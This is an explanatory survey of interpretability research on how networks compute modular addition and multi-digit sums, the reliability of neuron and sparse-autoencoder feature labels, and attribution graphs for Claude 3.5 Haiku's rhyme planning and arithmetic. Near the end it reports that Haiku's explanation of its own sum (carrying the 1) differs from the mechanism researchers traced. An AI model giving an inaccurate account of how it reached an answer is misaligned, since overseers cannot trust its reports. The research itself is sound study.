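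They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock formula might have thought it was a fairly good explanation with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions to see what determines which algorithm a network uses. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to use the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention tended to use the Pizza. The transition between them was sharp and came at a higher share of learned attention in wider networks. The researchers suggest this is because extra width benefits the linear layers more than the attention heads. Some networks seemed to run both algorithms, on different circles.

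Many networks fitted neither description. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The strict criterion may explain part of this discrepancy, but the mathematics above describes only a selected group of networks.

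Even within that group, the explanation is incomplete. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, note that Zhong and colleagues established the angle-doubling step by running every input through the MLP and checking the outputs. This shows what the layer computes but not how its neurons compute it, which Yip and colleagues set out to explain.

### From addition to other groups

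The numbers modulo $p$ form a group under addition, which is roughly a set of elements that can be combined and whose combinations can be undone. The rearrangements of five objects form another group, since one rearrangement followed by another is also a rearrangement. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks solve all such tasks in the same way, by representing each element as a matrix so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case.

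Their own figures suggest that the account fits some groups better than others. It explained 95–98% of the variance in the logits of the four networks trained modulo 113. It explained 59% in one network trained on rearrangements of five objects, although it fitted that network's input and output weights almost perfectly.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined networks trained on the same rearrangement task and found a different mechanism, which they supported with causal experiments. The mechanism uses cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. For example, one block contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. If a network determines which block contains the answer for several different ways of dividing the group, only one answer remains. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in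 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, take this as refuting the claim that one algorithm covers all groups.

McCracken and colleagues then propose another candidate for a common algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under that theorem, if a number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must equal 10 modulo 91. A prime modulus cannot be split into smaller factors, so numbers cannot be grouped exactly by remainder in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate groupings instead.

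In the example with $p = 7$, a neuron that follows a cosine wave of frequency 1 with its peak at 1 is positive for the answers 0, 1 and 2. A neuron of frequency 2 with the same peak is positive for 1, 4 and 5, which are neighbours when going round the circle in steps of 4. Only 1 is in both sets. On this account, Clock and Pizza networks both narrow down the answer by overlapping sets like these, but they compute the sets differently.

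McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers and a range of moduli and training settings. First-layer neurons closely followed simple waves, and in a large share of the settings, replacing the neurons with the fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. The number of frequencies also grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. Still, any neuron that follows a wave is positive on a set of this kind, so once the waves are established, the abstract description rules out little more. Their experiments covered only modular addition. They rely on Stander and colleagues for rearrangements and offer a conjecture for the groups in between.

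### Same mechanism or not

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much the same team, dispute that trained networks use the Clock. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each type. They took all the neurons with a given frequency and plotted the values entering them for every pair of inputs. If attention had already computed the angle of the sum, as the Clock requires, the points should form a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. A survey of at least 703 more trained networks gave nearly identical statistics for the two attention designs. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

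They did find that when a network receives the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, it produces a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut). They count the torus and the disc as versions of one solution because flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc.

The outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured did differ between their two networks. If the first hidden layer receives the same disc in both, the difference must arise later or from the way the frequencies combine. Whether two networks use the same mechanism thus depends on what one compares:

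| What one compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | Vary with the seed |
| Dependence of the logits on $a-b$ | Strong with constant attention, weak with learned attention |
| Shape of the values entering the first hidden layer | Disc for both kinds of attention, torus if the embeddings stay separate |
| Narrowing down by approximate blocks | Common to the designs McCracken and colleagues tested |
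| Answers | The same in every network that solves the task |

The claim that all networks learn one algorithm for modular addition is true for some of these rows and false for others. Predicting which sums have the smallest margin requires the second row, and the fourth does not help.

### Several explanations of one network

The question so far has been whether different networks work alike. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the evidence about a single network fits only one explanation, a property called identifiability. They chose networks small enough that they could list and test the candidate explanations.

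Méloux and colleagues' first network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

One way is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. When every possible circuit was run as its own network, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. Each of these had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, meaning ways to assign logic gates, such as AND or OR, to the neurons that were consistent with their activations. The total was about 45,500.

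The other way is to propose an algorithm and look for it in the activations. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test the first, a researcher picks neurons that might hold the intermediate result "A or B", replaces their activations with those from another run, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same change. The share of cases that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of locating these algorithms in the network with an accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

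| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the XOR network | about 45,500 | 159 |
| Median with hidden layers of 2 neurons | 38 | 8 |
| Median with hidden layers of 5 neurons | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians come from repeating the search on many networks trained to compute simple logic functions, excluding those where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpretation under the circuit-first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the other approach.

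These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. But choosing only the smallest circuits still left more than one, and "not both" is a different computation from "one without the other". Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues concede that language models might be different, but argue that anyone who thinks they are should show why.

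### Unrestricted maps

Researchers using the algorithm-first approach have to decide what counts as "holding" an intermediate result. It could be a neuron, a direction in the activations, or a complicated function of all the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible function is allowed, then under certain assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it, so a fit no longer shows which algorithm a network uses.

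The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still determine the input exactly, and that each possible output can be produced by some setting of that layer's activations. The others are that the inputs can be listed, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's order of layers, and that the network solves the task. Under these assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would do, and selects activations that produce the required output. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the information.

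This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues searched Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights for a one-step algorithm that solves the indirect-object task from the previous section. The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers accordingly. With a sufficiently complex map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models whose weights were still random. They also found the algorithm in the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

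However, accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the map, so the map had learned something about particular names. In a separate experiment, a small network received four short lists of numbers and had to answer "true" if the first two matched and the last two matched, or if neither pair did. Even complex maps reached only about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first list and then computes the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small.

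### Restricting the map, or accepting several explanations

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps neared a perfect score only late in training, improving roughly in step with the model itself, while complex maps scored near 100% throughout. This is some reason to trust linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can contribute part of the solution.

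The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained language model, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because most searches use linear methods, which would miss non-linear variables. Testing a map on inputs unlike those used to fit it avoids the assumption, and the test with new names did expose the lookup table.

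Another response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions but posit different underlying quantities. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough. They read the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's groups over patched directions as a disagreement about what an explanation is for.

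For researchers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an account of the parts left out of a circuit as well as those included. If several explanations still pass, researchers can report what those explanations have in common. This rules out any claim about which gates the XOR network uses, but for the constant-attention network it still leaves the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which anyone can check against all 3,481 sums.

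## Labels for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can't check a language model on every possible input, as they can with modular addition, so they use a sample to find out what one of its units does. They run a large collection of text through the model, sort the passages by how strongly the unit responds, and read the top ten or twenty. If all of these are about cricket, they call it the cricket unit. The label implies that the unit means cricket in any text, including text nobody has looked at, but they have only observed that it is active on the passages they read.

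### One neuron, two datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that this step can go wrong. In BERT, they found neurons that seemed to encode one clear concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. They called this an interpretability illusion, a term that Makelov and colleagues later used for patched directions. The illusion also affected linear combinations of neurons, so replacing a single neuron with a better direction does not automatically avoid it.

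The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 5 when a passage contains a football score and by 5 when it contains a legal citation. A collection of newspaper articles has thousands of scores and hardly any citations, so the top twenty passages are all about football. In a collection of court judgments, the top twenty all contain citations. A label based on either set would fit all twenty passages but be wrong about the neuron, because it would leave out the other trigger. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to gaps like these, since common text collections cover only narrow slices of the sentences that English allows.

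They also blamed the geometry of BERT's embedding space. Some passages will score highest along any direction in the activations, even a random one. If passages with similar activations tend to be similar in content, the twenty highest-scoring passages will often share a theme whether or not the network uses that direction.

The top examples are also a poor sample of the neuron's behaviour. A neuron that is active on 1% of the words in a ten-million-word collection is active in 100,000 places. Reading the twenty strongest examples reveals very little about the rest, which may account for much of the neuron's influence on the output.

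Some neurons are safer to label than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) focuses on neurons that push the model towards one particular next token, and argues that these are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. Its examples came from the Pile, a large text collection assembled from many smaller ones, and every set of top passages included text from at least two of these, which is a reasonable precaution. The paper concedes that a neuron could still be misleading if all its strongest activations came from one kind of text, and it leaves weaker activations to later work.

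### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE has two parts. An encoder converts an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ removes negative values and helps to keep most of the strengths at zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

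$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where the first term is the error in the reconstruction and the second is a penalty for using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser lists and worse reconstructions. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest strengths.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss has one term for reconstruction error and one for sparsity. Neither measures what a feature means or how the model later uses the activation. Researchers hope that limiting each token to a few features will make each feature stand for one thing. They still identify that thing by reading the passages on which the feature is active, as they did with neurons.

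Whoever trains the SAE also has to choose its dictionary size, the number of features available. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. All eight used between 35 and 44 features at a time on average. The reconstruction error fell steadily from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, with no point at which adding features stopped helping.

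In the best-known application, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported extracting interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. ("Monosemantic" means having a single meaning.) Leask and colleagues note that, in this work, a larger SAE had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. So the method yields features that people can label in a model of practical importance, but a feature for one element might be something Claude uses or a product of the SAE's spare capacity.

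### Changing the dictionary size

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary of features could be canonical, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (its features do not break down into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an SAE is complete by stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the model's activations are then reconstructed better, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so the paper classifies features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It treats a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

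The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 that were new compared with the SAE half its size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Smaller SAEs therefore leave out some things entirely and describe others coarsely.

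A larger dictionary can cause a different problem by merging features that are separate in the network. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn these six features and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and describe the same square with one feature. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution because it is sparser, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

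Leask and colleagues tested whether real SAEs do this by training an SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of another SAE. The new SAE had 2,304 "meta-features", about four of which were active for each original feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-features for rugby included sport, references to Ireland and words beginning with R. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's meta-features and had to pick the feature from five candidates, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

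The meta-features explained only 55% of the variance in the directions they were trained on, which leaves much of "Einstein" unexplained. The breakdown also comes from a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary size somebody chose, and it is no more likely to be final than the dictionary it breaks down. But it is evidence against reading a feature's label as the name of an indivisible concept in the model. Leask and colleagues studied two models and no very large SAEs, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

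### Changing only the seed

If SAEs uncover something in the model, two SAEs of the same size trained on the same activations should at least agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M by training two TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

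Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the total similarity across pairs as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Vectors that meet this threshold can be about 45 degrees apart, but that is much closer than chance, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

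Only 42% of the features were shared across seeds. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

The unmatched features have worse labels on average, but some have very good ones, which suggests that they aren't all noise. Paulo and Belrose scored each label by asking a language model to use it to identify which of 200 passages activated the feature, when half of them did. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest partner under the other seed had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about single characters inside longer words. A researcher with the first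 SAE would have reported a Supreme Court feature in Pythia that a researcher with the second would have had no reason to report.

The amount of disagreement depends on the kind of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older design with a sparsity penalty, found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this design produces more consistent features than TopK. They also found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

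### Features that vary inside a region that does not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called features stable if they recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%.

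On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This is much better than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model, the part of the network and the dictionary size all differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. They also tried other kinds of SAE on the same layer:

| SAE type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
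| ReLU with a penalty (the older design) | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (each feature learns its own threshold) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

A team that wants features to recur across seeds can therefore use the older design and accept a worse reconstruction. Agreement between seeds is still weaker evidence than it may appear, because it can result from the method itself. For example, the penalty favours a "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features with every seed.

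Labels for unstable features mostly described spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while labels for stable features more often described phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones were active less often.

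Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features share some structure across runs. In their GPT-2 experiments, the main dimensions spanned by one run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs well. Two SAEs may cover the same region of the activations with different sets of directions, just as a position on a map can be given as distances east and north or as distances along two other axes.

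They used artificial data, whose true features they knew, to check that this can happen. Of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also located the plane, but the features in it recurred only about a quarter of the time.

The smaller the shared region is, the more informative it is about the features inside it. In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over roughly 59–65% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80% for stable features. Knowing that a feature lies in a region that large reveals little about the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments do not show that every unstable feature arises in this way. Where the explanation holds, a researcher could reasonably claim that GPT-2 keeps spelling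 information in a certain region, but not that it has a feature for words starting with "Tro".

More training does not remove the problem, as the unstable share levelled off at around 8% after ten billion tokens. Combining runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its labels scored slightly higher (0.85 compared with 0.82).

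### Usefulness as a defence

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a practically useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task. On this view, if the features work for the task, it hardly matters that another seed would have produced different ones.

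When sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are used to detect a known property, the natural test is to compare them with an ordinary probe on the raw activations. If the probe does as well, the SAE has not improved detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) used probing as its test case, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites it as evidence that SAEs often fail to generalize. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind reported negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent.

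These results concern only the use of SAEs to detect something already known. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher must already know what to look for. An SAE produces thousands of candidate features without labelled examples, which could be valuable to someone who has no idea what might be wrong with a model, even if a probe later does the detecting. A label then serves as a suggestion to follow up. It also matters less whether the dictionary is reproducible, since training with a second seed provides more suggestions. But this defence gives up the claim that a label states what the feature means, and a suggestion still needs a test that it could fail.

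### Comparing with a random network

Labels can pass tests they should fail. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These networks had learned nothing about language, yet automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of their features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that labels could score highly on a random GPT-2. But comparing SAEs trained with different seeds gave information that a high label score does not, and made the trained and random networks easy to tell apart. SAEs on the trained GPT-2 had a large set of features that were stable across a wide range of similarity thresholds, while most features on the random one were unstable.

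Random networks can yield readable features partly because the structure comes from the text. Each token still enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without erasing the differences between them. Such a network can therefore yield a feature that is active on the word "the" even though no layer has computed anything useful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper proposes rerunning the whole interpretability method on networks that cannot contain the claimed mechanism, and reporting a finding only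 if the real network clearly does better.

To do this, a researcher chooses a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy or how well a feature's label predicts its activity. She computes $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ for the real model and then repeats the analysis on $B$ random versions, which give $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions with } T_b \geq T_{\mathrm{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

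If none of 20 random versions matches the real model, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If two match, it is 3/21, or 0.14, and the researcher has little reason to attribute the finding to training. If training has nothing to do with a finding, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or lower is at most 5%, however many random versions she uses.

The paper applies the test to probes, using 100 random versions of the network for each. The first probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. It did far better than guessing at every layer, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the same probe on random networks at any layer. The gap widened in later layers, so the result fails to show that BERT has learned something about sentiment, but it isn't evidence that BERT hasn't. For parts of speech, probing BERT worked better than probing the random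 networks only in the middle layers. Other layers also contained the information, but much of it was already present in the tokens.

In the third example, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia 160M. Here the random versions kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe could still explain about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by around 25 standard deviations. The model's layers therefore do learn something about geography, but comparing the probe with guessing would credit them with a lot of information that the embeddings already contained.

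For large models, the paper suggests controls that need less compute, such as shuffling the labels, randomising a single block of layers or rotating the activations at random. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe is fitting noise, and randomising layers shows how much of the result was already in the input. The full control takes a lot of compute for SAE features, because it requires training a separate SAE on each random network.

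The paper describes beating a random network as a low bar. The made-up neuron that responds to football scores and legal citations would clear it easily if it had learned both responses in training. A researcher who tested the neuron only on newspapers would find that the football label predicts its activity far better than labels do in random networks. She would still be wrong about what the neuron's activity means, because she would have to test it on legal text, such as a court judgment, to discover that it also responds to citations.

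## Claude 3.5 Haiku: planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

How a model gets from a prompt to an answer depends on how its features affect one another, which a feature's label doesn't explain. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to map those effects, called the attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The second paper concludes that Haiku can plan the end of a rhyming line before it starts the line, and that it adds two-digit numbers by a different method from the one it describes when asked.

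### Building the graph

The first step is to make a more readable copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the MLP. "Cross-layer" means that a feature at one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

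$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the running total of activations at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active per token.

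Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the gap between each real MLP output and the predicted one, and add the gap back as an "error node", which affects the output but has no label. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

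Freezing also makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and the connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, then $s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to the input of $t$, whose total input is the sum of all such contributions. These are the arrows of the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers prune the nodes and arrows that matter little to the output, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group features with related labels by hand and draw a diagram of the groups.

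The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by intervening in that model. They set a group of features to a negative multiple of its usual strength, or inject features from another prompt, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results. Some agreement is still automatic, because the procedure holds the layers up to a chosen point at preset values, so direct effects within those layers cannot contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

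### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", choosing the most likely token at each step.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected improvisation, in which the model writes most of the line without planning the rhyme and then picks a rhyming word at the end.

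The team then changed the features at the newline and measured the effect in two ways. They either kept the second line fixed up to "starving" and looked only at how it would end, or let Haiku write the whole line again, 500 times for each change. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* include these:

| Change at the newline | Endings with the line fixed up to "starving" | Last word with the whole line rewritten |
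|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", add "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, add an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The last column gives the most direct evidence about planning. Haiku ended with "green" far more often when it could write the whole line, although the researchers injected the feature at only a third of the strength. It wrote lines that lead up to the word, such as one about evading the farmer, "so youthful and green". If Haiku chose its ending only at the last word, we would not expect the earlier words to lead up to it.

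The researchers also traced what led Haiku to write "like" in the original line. The "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

The researchers tried the same push towards "green" at each token in turn, and it worked only at the newline. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that a strong enough push makes the model write "green" wherever it is applied. *Planning or Improvisation?*, a September 2026 follow-up on open models, calls the newline result the sharpest piece of evidence for planning.

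The rewritten lines also show that the plan only loosely determines the last word. Without any intervention, only 22% of them ended in "rabbit", and a third ended in "it", as in "stab it". When "rabbit" was suppressed, the share ending in "habit", the model's other candidate, fell from 34% to 26%.

A project page on Manifund, a funding site, slightly understates Anthropic's evidence by describing it as a single piece for a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and report that Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% figure may be too high. Many of the new lines no longer rhymed. For example, after a first line ending in "light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

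This test shows that Haiku can write towards a word that the team inserted. The figure for how often it does so on its own is lower, as the team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the other poems or Haiku doesn't always plan.

### 36 + 59

Feature labels can be checked much more strictly in arithmetic than in poetry. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted how strongly each feature activated on each sum. Each plot fully describes that feature's behaviour on these prompts.

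For 36 + 59, the graph splits into paths that run side by side. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. Another path fixes the last digit, which is addition modulo 10. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and this feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (There is also a path of intermediate precision.)

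The middle steps act as a lookup table, and the mathematics of a single layer explains why the network needs them. A feature's input is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, say $u(a) + v(b)$, and the feature is active when the total passes a threshold. But

$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]$$

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one on the right must too. The feature is then also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two numbers.

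Interventions supported the split between the two paths. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path stopped working while the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the account doesn't predict the exact digit Haiku gives when one of them is disrupted.

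Lindsey and colleagues found that one of these features, for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", is also active outside arithmetic prompts, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Haiku has to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku gave 1998 instead. This is direct evidence that the mechanism carries over to a new domain, and few of the findings so far have such evidence.

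The arithmetic work also indicates how far to trust labels in general. Ameisen and colleagues report that they made many mistakes when they labelled these features from ordinary text, before they had the plots. For instance, they mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5.

Other researchers describe addition in language models differently. Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together produce the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using the Clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues consider the features they found broadly consistent with both accounts, although some, such as one for numbers that begin with 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

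### Haiku's account of its own sum

After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

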